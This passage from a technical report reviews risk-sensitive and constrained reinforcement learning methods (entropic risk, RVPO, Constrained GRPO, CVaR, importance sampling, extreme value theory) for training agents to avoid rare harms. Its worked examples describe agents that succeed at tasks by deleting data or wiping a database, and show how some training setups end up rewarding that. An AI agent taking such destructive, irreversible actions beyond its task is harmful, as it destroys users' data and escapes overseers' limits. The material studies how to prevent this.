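| β | Success | Harmless failure | Deletion at −10 | Deletion at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.75 | 0.75 | −9.25 | −88.00 |
| −0.1 | 2.25 | 1.43 | −13.29 | −69.98 |
| −0.3 | 2.57 | 2.31 | −17.23 | −23.33 |
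| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −7.00 | −7.00 |

At β = −0.3, a success still has a small lead over a harmless failure, and the objective ranks the cautious policy A above policy B. At β = −0.1, the lead is larger, but the objective rates the two policies about equally. A β of around −0.3 would therefore be reasonable for this example, as long as no loss is much worse than 10. If a deletion scores −100, even β = −0.1 is close to the limit, and successes and harmless failures get almost identical advantages.

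The ranking of policies depends on β multiplied by the reward. A developer who multiplies every reward by ten has to divide β by ten to keep the same ranking, whereas CVaR ranks the policies the same way without any adjustment. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* notes that the entropic measure, unlike CVaR, isn't "coherent". Coherence requires, among other things, that doubling every reward doubles the measure.

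A trainer could choose β automatically for each group. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) does this with positive β to search for the best solution to a problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* gives the full rule. The trainer rescales the exponentials to sum to 1, then picks the β at which their KL divergence from equal weights is ln 2.

With the sign reversed, this rule would give β of about −0.23 for the group if the deletion scores −10 and about −0.025 if it scores −100. The deletion would get about five times the average weight in both cases, so choosing β automatically hides how severe the deletion is, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does. The rule also has no solution when half or more of the runs tie for the lowest reward, which is common if most rewards are 0 or 1.

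### Numerical problems

At β = −1, a reward of −100 requires computing e¹⁰⁰, which is too large for 32-bit floating point. A GRPO trainer can avoid this by subtracting the group's largest exponent from every exponent before exponentiating. This divides the numerator and the mean by the same number, so the advantages don't change.

The problem is harder for methods with a critic, because the critic has to learn the expected exponential of all future rewards. Predicting the logarithm would keep the numbers small, but Thoppe and colleagues point out that a single sample doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of an average. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) had a critic learn the exponentials directly on a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. Its values and gradients almost vanished with negative β and became enormous with positive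 β.

Their method, rsEAC, still compares exponentials, but the network outputs their logarithm. If x is the network's output and y is the logarithm of its target, the gradient contains the unstable factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). They rewrite it as

e^(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y)

where f always lies between −1 and 1. All the instability is now in the first factor. For each batch, the trainer subtracts a constant from the exponents and clips the results, to between −5 and 5 in the robot tests. The first factor can then be at most e⁵, or about 148, times as large for one sample as for another. This keeps the updates stable, but it also limits how much more a catastrophe can count than an ordinary outcome.

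Granados and Pacheco tested rsEAC on simulated machines, adding random noise to the reward in certain regions. On an inverted pendulum, it learned to avoid the noisy region with β = −1 and to seek it out with β = 1, with high average returns in both cases. R-AC, an earlier method that learns the exponentials directly, produced poor policies. On the simulated robots Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, rsEAC mostly avoided the noisy regions and beat R-AC every time. It performed about as well overall as the strongest rival method, and better on Ant.

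The noise averaged zero, so these tests measured avoidance of variance, not of rare disasters. For the robots, the researchers chose β from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025. They acknowledge that β needs tuning for each task and that the method may still be unstable in some settings. For GRPO, which has no critic, the more relevant problem is that one run can dominate a group, which better arithmetic doesn't solve.

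### RVPO

The same exponential formula can combine several scores for one run. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, want to stop a high score on one component of a reward from making up for a failure on another. They build on GDPO, which normalises each component separately across the group and then averages the results. RVPO replaces the average with a soft minimum:

A = −(1/k) log( (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−k Zⱼ) )

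where Zⱼ is a run's normalised score on component j and M is the number of components. This is the entropic risk measure with β = −k, applied to the components of a single run. As k approaches zero, it becomes GDPO's average, and as k grows, it approaches the lowest component score. For small k, it's roughly the average minus k/2 times the variance between components.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions. Another language model judged each answer against 5 to 17 criteria, and k rose from 0.5 to 2 during training. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, for the best and final checkpoints of each run. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

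| Method | 7B, best | 7B, end | 14B, best | 14B, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with one overall score | 0.196 ± 0.022 | 0.160 ± 0.036 | 0.242 ± 0.011 | 0.143 ± 0.117 |
| GDPO (average) | 0.192 ± 0.006 | 0.022 ± 0.026 | 0.207 ± 0.032 | 0.042 ± 0.084 |
| RVPO | 0.214 ± 0.010 | 0.152 ± 0.040 | 0.254 ± 0.017 | 0.217 ± 0.044 |
| Strict minimum | 0.190 ± 0.013 | 0.041 ± 0.070 | 0.243 ± 0.005 | 0.157 ± 0.077 |

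RVPO clearly beats GDPO, especially at the end of training, where GDPO's scores collapse. RVPO's advantage over GRPO with one overall score is much less certain. RVPO is also sensitive to k. In single runs with the 7B model, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, but raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for k on the same medical task, without a separate development set.

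They also trained models to call tools, scoring them separately on correct formatting and on calling the right tool with the right arguments. Neither score measured harm. Models trained with RVPO learned the format faster, but their final accuracy was about the same as with GDPO (71.9% for both at 1.5 billion parameters).

For an agent that can take destructive actions, the components could be task success and safety, each scored 0 or 1. Suppose in a group of eight runs, three succeed safely, four fail harmlessly and one succeeds by deleting data. In a second group, five runs succeed by deleting data and three fail harmlessly. The table shows the combined scores before a final normalisation over the whole batch, which doesn't change their order.

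| Group | Run | Average | RVPO, k = 1 | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | Safe success | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| One deletion | Harmless failure | −0.31 | −0.53 | −1.00 |
| One deletion | Success with deletion | −0.82 | −1.98 | −2.65 |
| Five deletions | Harmless failure | 0 | −0.67 | −1.29 |
| Five deletions | Success with deletion | 0 | −0.27 | −0.77 |

When deletions are rare, RVPO penalises them more heavily than the average does. But when most runs delete data, RVPO ranks the runs that delete data above those that fail the task harmlessly. This happens because task failure is then the rarer fault, so normalisation gives it the more extreme score and the soft minimum concentrates on it. Task success can therefore outweigh safety even with a strict minimum.

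Giving safety a larger weight in the raw reward doesn't help, because normalisation cancels it. Montero and colleagues point out that the weight has to be applied after normalisation. In the second group, multiplying the normalised safety score by 3 would again rank the harmless failures above the deletions, at −0.60 compared with −1.67. In their single runs on the medical criteria, RVPO scored lower with weights of this kind than without them.

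RVPO can also give a faulty detector too much weight. When Montero and colleagues added random errors to one criterion at a rate of 50%, RVPO gave that criterion 1.2 times its equal share of the weight, compared with about 2.1 times for the strict minimum. Medical scores barely changed in these tests. A harm detector that consistently flags the same harmless command would be a more serious problem, but they didn't test errors of that kind.

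## Limits on how often or how badly an agent may cause harm

Constrained training lets a developer specify directly how much harm is acceptable. The methods so far instead require someone to choose a penalty, an α or a β, which sets that limit only indirectly. For example, a developer using constrained training can ask for the highest task success among policies that delete data in at most one run in 1,000, and let the training algorithm find the penalty that meets this limit.

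### How a multiplier works

Let R be the task reward, C a cost that records harm separately, and d the limit on the average cost. The trainer wants the highest E[R] for which E[C] ≤ d. The usual approach is to maximise

E[R] − λ (E[C] − d)

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, this is ordinary training with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. After each batch, the trainer compares the measured cost with the limit and changes the penalty:

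λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (measured cost − d))

The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the limit on deletions is 0.1% of runs and the trainer can choose only between policies A and B from the first example. A never deletes data, while B succeeds more often but deletes data in 0.5% of runs. As calculated earlier, the two score equally when the penalty λ is 18. Below 18 the trainer chooses B, which exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Above 18 it chooses A, which is below the limit, so λ falls. Training would alternate between the two and spend about a fifth of its time on B. The deletion rate would average 0.1%, but a developer who stopped training while the trainer was using B would deploy an agent that deletes data five times as often as the limit allows.

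Multipliers do not guarantee that an agent stays within the harm limit during training, because the penalty rises only after the agent has violated the limit. Such violations should preferably happen in a sandbox.

### What to limit

A developer can limit the average cost, the probability that the cost exceeds some level, or the CVaR of the cost, which is the average cost of the most costly fraction α of runs. A policy can meet one of these limits and violate another. In an earlier example, policy C lost $100 in 10% of its runs and policy D lost $900 in 1%.

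| Limit | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of at most $10 | $10, allowed | $9, allowed |
| Any loss in at most 5% of runs | 10%, not allowed | 1%, allowed |
| CVaR at 5% of at most $150 | $100, allowed | $180, not allowed |

A limit on the average cost restricts the tail only loosely. If costs are never negative, CVaR at level α can be at most the average divided by α. An average of $10 therefore allows a CVaR of up to $200 at 5% and $1,000 at 1%, so the restriction is weakest for the rarest losses. A limit on the probability of a violation does not bound how bad the violation can be.

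With a yes-or-no cost, the choice between the three hardly matters because they all depend only on the probability of harm. A developer who wants to limit severity separately has to measure it first.

### Constrained GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) adds multipliers to GRPO. The method records whether each run as a whole violates each constraint, and sets a limit on how often runs may do so. The weights on the reward and the constraints are positive and always sum to 1, so a badly violated constraint can account for almost all of the update.

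The obvious way to build this is to combine the signals first,

S = λ_R R − λ_C C

and then normalise S within the group as GRPO normalises any reward. But the standard deviation of S depends on all the weights at once. Each signal's effective weight becomes its own weight times its own standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of S. Changing one multiplier therefore changes the effective weight of every other signal too.

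Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each signal separately and then combine the results:

Â = λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C

where Z_R and Z_C are the normalised reward and cost. The weights still compete, because they sum to 1, but they no longer share a divisor. RLVP's two channels use the same order, though without a limit that adjusts the weights.

The order can matter a lot, as two groups of eight runs show. In the first, all eight runs succeed, but one deletes data. In the second, four runs succeed and four fail harmlessly.

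| Group | Weights | Run | Advantage, combining first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion, all succeed | 0.99 on reward, 0.01 on cost | Deletion | −2.65 | −0.03 |
| No deletion, half succeed | 0.01 on reward, 0.99 on cost | Success | +1.00 | +0.01 |

If only one signal varies within a group, combining the signals before normalising them cancels that signal's weight. The trainer could lower the cost multiplier almost to zero and still penalise the deletion at full strength. It could also move nearly all the weight to safety and still reward task success at full strength in every group without a violation, which is most groups for a fairly safe agent.

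The earlier group of eight had four successes, three harmless failures and one deletion. If the deletion has a task reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and both weights are 0.5, normalising reward and cost separately before combining them gives each success an advantage of about +0.69, each harmless failure −0.31 and the deletion −1.82. The gap between success and harmless failure is 1.00, twice the reward weight, and increasing the deletion's cost would not shrink it. With a fixed penalty of 100 inside a single reward, the gap was 0.03.

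Even if the cost were measured in dollars, the deletion would still get −1.82 no matter how much it destroyed, because it is the only run in the group with a non-zero cost.

Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't preserve the original objective exactly, so λ is no longer the penalty for each deletion. This matters less than it would with a fixed penalty, because if the effective penalty is too weak, the agent stays over its limit and λ keeps rising.

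### Tests in a gridworld, driving and mathematics

The simplest test was a 10 × 10 grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Each violation had a limit of 1%. Over five training runs, normalising first gave steadier learning, and the violation rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers adjusted. Combining first pushed both rates almost to zero early and held them there, although the multipliers were small, as we would expect from the deletion row in the table above.

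The multipliers no longer controlled the trade-off, and in the driving test the same fault made the agent less safe. Near-zero violations are therefore not necessarily the better result, even for an agent that can delete a database.

For that test, Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path. The reward included progress and comfort. At least 99% of runs had to avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and go in the right direction. When they combined the signals before normalising them, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and didn't reach the 99% limit for staying on the drivable area. When they normalised first, the car stayed on the drivable area more often within about 1,000 training steps. When collisions became more common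 around step 2,500, their weight rose sharply.

The table shows results on a set of difficult scenes. The first three result columns and the first overall score come from real scenes. PPO-Lagrangian also uses multipliers, but it trains a critic.

| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Right direction | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
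| GRPO, zero reward for any violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Setting the whole reward to zero after any violation made the car less safe on two of the three constraints than it was before training. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, since a run that breaks one rule then scores the same as a run that breaks them all. Normalising first did better than combining first on every measure in the table, but PPO-Lagrangian had fewer collisions. No method met all three 99% limits on these scenes.

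The mathematics test reversed the usual roles by rewarding short answers and treating correctness, format and giving an integer as constraints. With normalising first, the 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of grade-school problems right, with answers averaging 257 tokens. Combining first let it trade correct answers for short ones, and it got 73.1% right with an average of 120 tokens. Normalising first was also more accurate in the smaller models, by seven percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and five at 3 billion. PPO-Lagrangian was far less accurate at those two sizes but reached 89.1% at 7 billion.

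### A clinical agent

*GPAGENTBENCH-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies Constrained GRPO to an agent that acts over many steps through language, which none of the tests above involved. The agent works as a general practitioner with a simulated patient. It can ask questions, examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer the patient to a specialist. The cases come from 2,428 real records that two senior physicians checked.

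Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 485 cases, of which 201 needed a referral. The worst error is to locally treat a patient who needed a specialist. The safety cost covers both this error and unnecessary referrals, and a second cost covers the price of diagnostic tests.

| Method | Correct diagnosis | Missed referrals | Unnecessary referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
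| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

Constrained GRPO did better than GRPO on all three measures, but it missed only about three fewer of the 201 patients who needed referral, and it still missed more than four in five. Some larger models missed fewer without any of this training. GPT-5.4 missed 51.2% and Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3%, though Kimi also referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated locally. Chen and colleagues call the result far from clinically acceptable.

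The paper caps the safety multiplier λ at 6 to keep training stable, and states that the method has no formal safety guarantee. A cap can defeat the purpose of a multiplier, because once λ reaches it, the penalty is fixed even if the agent is still far over its harm limit.

The earlier choice between deleting a folder immediately and copying it first, where a tenth of the groups had no backup, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reward measures only the finished task and its speed, with a weight of 1, and the cost records lost data. After separate normalisation, deleting immediately has an average advantage of

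1 − 0.1 λ

because its speed earns +1 in every group and the lost data costs λ in a tenth of them. The multiplier has to exceed 10 before training favours the copy. With a cap of 6, the advantage never falls below +0.4, so the trainer would go on teaching the agent to delete immediately, however much data it lost. This doesn't show that the cap held back the clinical agent, but a developer who uses one should check whether the multiplier is stuck at it.

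### Limits on each kind of request

An average limit constrains only the average across whatever the trainer pools together. In the earlier example, a policy worked perfectly on 99 tasks and destroyed data half the time on the hundredth. Its overall rate of destruction is 0.5%, so it would meet a pooled limit of 1%, and the multiplier would fall to zero while the policy still often destroyed data on that one task.

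Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, address this problem for agents that must stay within a budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The budget varies from one request to the next, so a single limit on how often runs overspend would let an agent overspend often on tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. They therefore set a separate limit for each budget size. Two of their rewards, Rate and Dual, use a penalty learned separately for each size.

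Limiting how often runs exceed their budgets still allows some runs at every budget size to do so, so it doesn't guarantee that each request stays within budget. Only stopping a run when it reaches its budget would enforce the budget every time.

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, mainly on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out users' requests. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Penalising overspending substantially improved both compliance and success within budget, compared with rewarding success alone. The best compliance generally came from a fixed reward of −1 for any run that overspent, not from the learned penalties. Dual, which combines a learned penalty with a penalty for the size of the overspend, came closest on average to the highest success rate within each budget.

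The caps on the learned penalties may be part of the reason. Rate's penalty can't exceed 1, so a run that succeeds over budget never scores below one that fails within it. With a fixed −1, the failed run within budget always scores higher. A cap like Rate's is reasonable when the budget limits tokens, but if it limited deleted data, an agent that finished its task by wiping a database would never score below one that failed harmlessly.

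Separate limits for each kind of task would catch the dangerous hundredth task, but each would then rest on fewer observed violations.

### Whether controlling the average controls the tail

In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) compare average cost with CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes. They trained 175 policies for simulated robots, using seven methods and five random seeds on each of five navigation and walking tasks. The cost was a small penalty for large movements plus an occasional spike. For 18 of the 175 policies, the average cost was within the limit but the CVaR exceeded it.

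That is about one policy in ten, and the test could have missed others. Hou and colleagues ran each policy for 20 episodes and computed CVaR over the worst 5%, which is a single episode. A policy that causes a disaster in one episode out of 200 would complete 20 episodes without one about 90% of the time.

How well the average cost predicts the tail also depends on the task. Each pair in the table gives the average cost, then the CVaR. CPPO gives extra weight to high-cost episodes, and BCPPO is Hou and colleagues' method.

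| Method | Push1 (navigation) | Goal1 (navigation) | Hopper (walking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.435, 1.332 | 1.461, 2.013 | 0.089, 0.099 |
| CPPO | 0.128, 0.284 | 0.021, 0.053 | 0.008, 0.009 |
| BCPPO | 0.098, 0.198 | 0.123, 0.173 | 0.012, 0.013 |

On Hopper, the CVaR (the average cost over the worst outcomes) is barely higher than the overall average cost, so limiting one nearly limits the other. On Push1, PPO-Lagrangian's CVaR is three times its average cost. The other two methods had lower CVaRs in all three tasks, but on Hopper their reward was less than a quarter of PPO-Lagrangian's.

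BCPPO keeps the limit on average cost and adds a penalty for actions whose future cost is hard to predict. Five networks predict the cost, and the penalty grows with their disagreement. The penalty doesn't limit the tail of the cost distribution. The multiplier that enforces the average-cost limit also scales the penalty, so the penalty is zero whenever the multiplier is zero. On one walking task, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of logged updates, so the disagreement penalty can explain little of the result there.

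Agents can stay within a limit on average while often exceeding it, as a study of computer security shows. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained five cooperating agents to defend a simulated company network. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. Restoring a compromised machine takes it offline, so each episode had a budget of 50 restores.

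| Method | Average restores | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 355.4 | 100% |
| Multipliers and a fallback | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| Fuller system, ACD³-GAT | 48.2 | 13.8% |

ACD³-GAT keeps its average cost within the limit of 50 but still goes over budget in about one episode in seven. The method with the simpler safeguards does much better, but its fallback takes over once the budget runs out, so the multipliers don't account for all of the improvement. The cost also counts every restore equally, whether it takes down a spare laptop or a critical server.

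ACD³-GAT also includes a CVaR term, which is meant to emphasise the episodes with the worst returns. The term uses the worst tenth of a batch of eight, which in practice means one episode. As printed, the formula subtracts a tenth of that episode's reward advantage, which gives the episode less weight. Even with the sign reversed, the term would target the episodes with the lowest security scores, which are not necessarily the ones with the most restores.

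*SafeDojo* (2026) focuses on the worst moments within a run. It uses Constrained GRPO to train a robot arm inside a learned video simulation, so collisions during training cause no damage. A network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. The run's cost is the average of the 16 highest predictions, so a brief collision still counts in a run with hundreds of safe steps. On a benchmark with obstacles near the target, the robot completed its task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than with the strongest alternative.

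However, SafeDojo still limits the average cost across runs to 0.2. A group of 16 runs would meet this limit if three had a cost of 1 and the others had none, because their average would be 0.19.

Limiting the whole distribution of costs is a more ambitious approach. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want a language model's harm costs to be no higher than those of a reference model at every quantile. This is first-order stochastic dominance, and it implies that every spectral risk measure, including CVaR at any level, is no worse either. Their method, RAD, estimates the quantiles from sampled responses and uses a multiplier to enforce

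∫₀¹ (q_ref(u) − q_new(u))₊ du ≥ κ

where q_ref and q_new are the cost quantiles of the reference model and the new one. On text-generation tests, RAD produced less harmful answers than a method that limits expected cost, including on prompts unlike its training data, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

However, the formula counts only the quantiles at which the new model is better. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 1, while the new one has a cost of 0 in 99% of its responses and 1,000 in the rest. The integral is 0.99, close to its maximum of 1, although the average cost is ten times higher and the worst cost is a thousand times higher. Chittepu and colleagues note that a large value doesn't certify dominance. They also offer a version that gives more weight to the high-cost quantiles. But even with all the weight spread evenly over the worst 5%, the new model would still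 score 0.8 out of 1.

Reversing the difference would close this gap. A limit on the integral of (q_new(u) − q_ref(u))₊ counts only the quantiles at which the new model is worse, and it would give the model in the example a violation of 9.99. If the integral is zero, the new model's tail is no worse than the reference's at any level. The protection would still depend on the reference, because if the reference agent deletes a database once in 200 runs, the limit would let the new agent do so just as often.

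## Learning from harms that rarely occur in sampled runs

A trainer can penalise a deletion only if a sampled run contains one. If 0.5% of an agent's runs delete data, as with policy B, a group of eight runs has a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.995⁸) of containing a deletion. A batch of 2,048 runs, or 256 such groups, contains about ten deletions on average. If one run in 10,000 deletes data, the average is 0.2 per batch, and about four batches in five contain no deletions.

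How the deletions are spread across tasks also matters. If every task carries the same small risk, the ten deletions land in about ten different groups. If instead the agent destroys data in half its runs on one task in 100 and never on the others, as in an earlier example, the deletions come from two or three groups with about four each. Those groups are very informative because they contain both runs that deleted data and runs of the same task that didn't. However, about 8% of batches would contain no dangerous tasks.

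### How many runs a tail estimate needs

If a share p of runs delete data, a sample of n runs contains about np deletions, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). To estimate p with a standard error of r times its value, a trainer therefore needs

n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

runs. The last column of the table uses r = 10%.

| Share of runs with a deletion | Groups of eight with a deletion | Deletions in 2,048 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of one deletion | Runs to estimate the share |
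|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 102 | 59 | 1,900 |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 10 | 598 | 19,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.2 | 29,956 | 999,900 |

Estimating CVaR takes at least as many runs. For a fixed threshold η, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula is an average over n runs, so its standard error is the standard deviation of (η − R)₊ divided by α√n. For policy B at α = 1% and η = 0, that is 70.5/√n. One batch of 2,048 runs would estimate the true CVaR of −5 with a standard error of about 1.6, and reducing that to 0.5 would take 19,900 runs. If the losses from deletions varied, with a standard deviation equal to their mean, a standard error of 0.5 would take twice as many runs.

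For losses between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves an error bound in which α always multiplies the number of runs, so at α = 1%, a batch of 2,048 runs counts as about 20. Bounds for unlimited losses need a further assumption. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that the distribution is not heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous losses are sufficiently rare. Bounds for VaR need no such assumption because VaR is only a quantile.

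The same noise affects the multipliers in constrained training. Suppose the limit is one deletion per 1,000 runs and the agent meets it exactly. About 13% of batches of 2,048 runs would contain no deletions, and about 15% would contain four or more, although the limit allows only about two. A trainer that adjusted the multiplier after every batch would mostly be reacting to chance.

### Why the signal fades

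The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Consider a single decision in which the model deletes data with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a parameter that training can change. A penalty of L for deleting contributes

−L p (1 − p)

to the gradient of the average reward. When p is small, halving it also halves the pressure to reduce it further. Each deletion in a batch lowers z by about the same amount, and cutting p to a tenth means lowering z by about 2.3. So each tenfold reduction takes roughly the same number of deletions, but the trainer needs ten times as many runs to collect them as it did for the previous one. A tail objective can make each deletion count for more, but it can't learn from deletions that never appear.

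The fading signal would matter less if agents retained what they had learned. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and labeled certain events catastrophic, such as moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong. At first, a person blocked these moves. Later, the agent could make them but received a penalty greater than anything it could earn in the game. It learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their rate seemed to settle at a low level instead of falling to zero. The researchers attribute this to the agent forgetting how bad a catastrophe was and having to cause one occasionally to relearn it.

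GRPO may be prone to the same problem because it learns from fresh runs, and once an agent has stopped deleting data, those runs contain no deletions to learn from. If the reference model deletes data more often than the current agent, the KL term will also push the agent back towards deleting.

### Larger groups

For a fixed number of runs, larger groups don't produce more deletions. The 2,048 runs still contain about ten when divided into groups of 64 instead of eight. The larger groups do allow a non-zero CVaR gradient at α = 2%, and GRPO can give the only deletion in a group an advantage as low as −7.94 instead of −2.65. But the batch now covers 32 tasks instead of 256. If one task in 100 is dangerous, 72% of batches contain no dangerous tasks, compared with 8% for groups of eight.

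Keeping all 256 tasks makes the batch 17 times as large when 0.5% of runs include a deletion, because each group needs 139 runs to have an even chance of containing one. At a rate of one deletion in 10,000 runs, each group needs 6,932 runs.

### Tasks that provoke the harm

A developer can make deletions more common by changing the tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks have no backup, and the agent deletes the only copy in half of those, so 0.5% of runs lose data, as before. If the developer removes the backup from half of all training tasks, a quarter of runs lose data, and almost every group without a backup contains a loss. SENTINEL, covered later, generates tasks that target an agent's failures. To change tasks this way, the developer needs some idea of what causes the harm and a sandbox where the damage doesn't matter.

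Raising the share of risky tasks in training also changes what the agent learns to do. Suppose deleting a folder immediately scores 1 if there is a backup and −10 if there isn't, while copying it first always scores 0.8. When 1% of folders have no backup, deleting immediately averages 0.89 and is the better choice. When half have no backup, it averages −4.50, so the agent learns to copy every folder first. Going from 1% to half is equivalent to weighting each task without a backup 99 times as heavily as the others. A developer may welcome the extra caution, but its strength depends on the mix of tasks rather than on anyone's judgement of how bad a deletion is.

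*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) identifies when training on a condition too often distorts the learned policy. Its main example is a self-driving car that practises on icy roads too often and then drives slowly in fair weather, because it can't see ice in advance. If the agent can observe the condition before it acts, changing how often the condition occurs doesn't change the best policy, as long as every condition still occurs sometimes. For example, an agent that can easily check for a backup should delete the original when it finds one and make a copy when it doesn't, however many backups the developer removes.

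The SAMPLR method lets the trainer choose difficult situations but redraws whatever the agent can't see, so that it occurs at its true frequency. At every step of a racing game with invisible ice, a second simulator started from the same position as the first, redrew the ice and supplied the outcome for training. On tracks with a realistic amount of ice, SAMPLR scored 616 and the uncorrected method 543. With ice on 40% of the track, the scores were 195 and 43. The uncorrected method had trained its agent on too little ice, probably because it favoured tracks where the agent could gain more reward.

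SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, and it needs the true frequency of each hidden condition. It would also help little in the folder example, because if the missing backup affects only the final outcome, redrawing that condition at its true rate makes the losses rare again.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the losses frequent and corrects for their frequency afterwards. If condition c has probability p(c) in reality and q(c) in training, the trainer multiplies each run's contribution by

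w(c) = p(c) / q(c)

In the folder example, runs without a backup get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and the others get 1.98. Deleting immediately then averages 0.5 × 0.02 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1.98 × 1 = 0.89, as it should. For the agent that deletes the only copy in half the tasks without a backup, 300 runs now give as precise an estimate of the rate of loss as 19,900 ordinary runs.

In GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantage, because group normalisation would cancel a weight applied to the reward if all runs in the group shared that weight. Correct weights leave the average gradient unchanged. They replace an occasional large push against deletion with frequent small ones, which reduces noise but doesn't stop the average push from shrinking.

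Greenberg and colleagues' driving test shows how this works when the trainer has to learn which conditions are dangerous. The car ahead made 20 random decisions per drive, each with a 0.2% chance of braking hard, so about 4% of drives included an emergency stop. The sampler made turns and emergency stops more common until the average training drive scored about as badly as the worst 1% of ordinary drives. Together with the gradual lowering of α, this oversampling reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. The trainer still drew a fifth of each batch from ordinary conditions, in case different conditions became dangerous as the driver improved.

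Extreme weights make training unstable, so Greenberg and colleagues limited them to between 1/5 and 5. In the folder example, the same limits would raise the weight on tasks without a backup from 0.02 to 0.2, so those tasks would count ten times as much as they should. Deleting immediately would then average about 0 instead of 0.89, and the agent would again learn to copy every folder.

### Replaying past failures

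A trainer can also save the runs in which the agent deleted data and reuse them. But a deletion saved from a much more reckless version of the agent would contribute nothing to the main objective because of GRPO's clipping. The trainer would need a separate loss for the saved runs, such as the DPO loss that Kovalenko and Redchych tested.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe is near. The agents learn from a store of recent experience, and once the catastrophes drop out of that store, nothing discourages the agents from repeating them. The researchers therefore keep the states that led up to each catastrophe in a permanent store, which supplies half of the second network's training examples. The trainer subtracts this network's prediction, multiplied by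 a constant λ, from the agent's expected reward. On toy problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophes indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they earned more reward and had fewer catastrophes.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, a perfect predictor reduces the average reward by at most λε. For a database agent, ε may not be small, since many legitimate tasks involve deleting data. Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes the network overestimate danger wherever it can't distinguish the two, the same distortion that removing too many backups causes.

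### Extrapolating from near-misses

Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from losses that are large but not extreme. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here X is the loss, σ sets the scale and ξ describes how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 1 or more, the average loss is infinite. A trainer fits σ and ξ to the losses above u and then computes

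CVaR(α) ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ), where s = P(X > u)/α

Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs lose more than $100, and the fit gives σ = $50 and ξ = 0.4. The estimated average loss in the worst 0.1% of runs is then about $970. A direct estimate would average the losses from only the two worst runs.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) builds this estimate into a training method called POTPG. At each update, the method tests 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles of the losses and picks one above which the distribution fits well. If no threshold gives a good fit, it uses the ordinary sample average instead.

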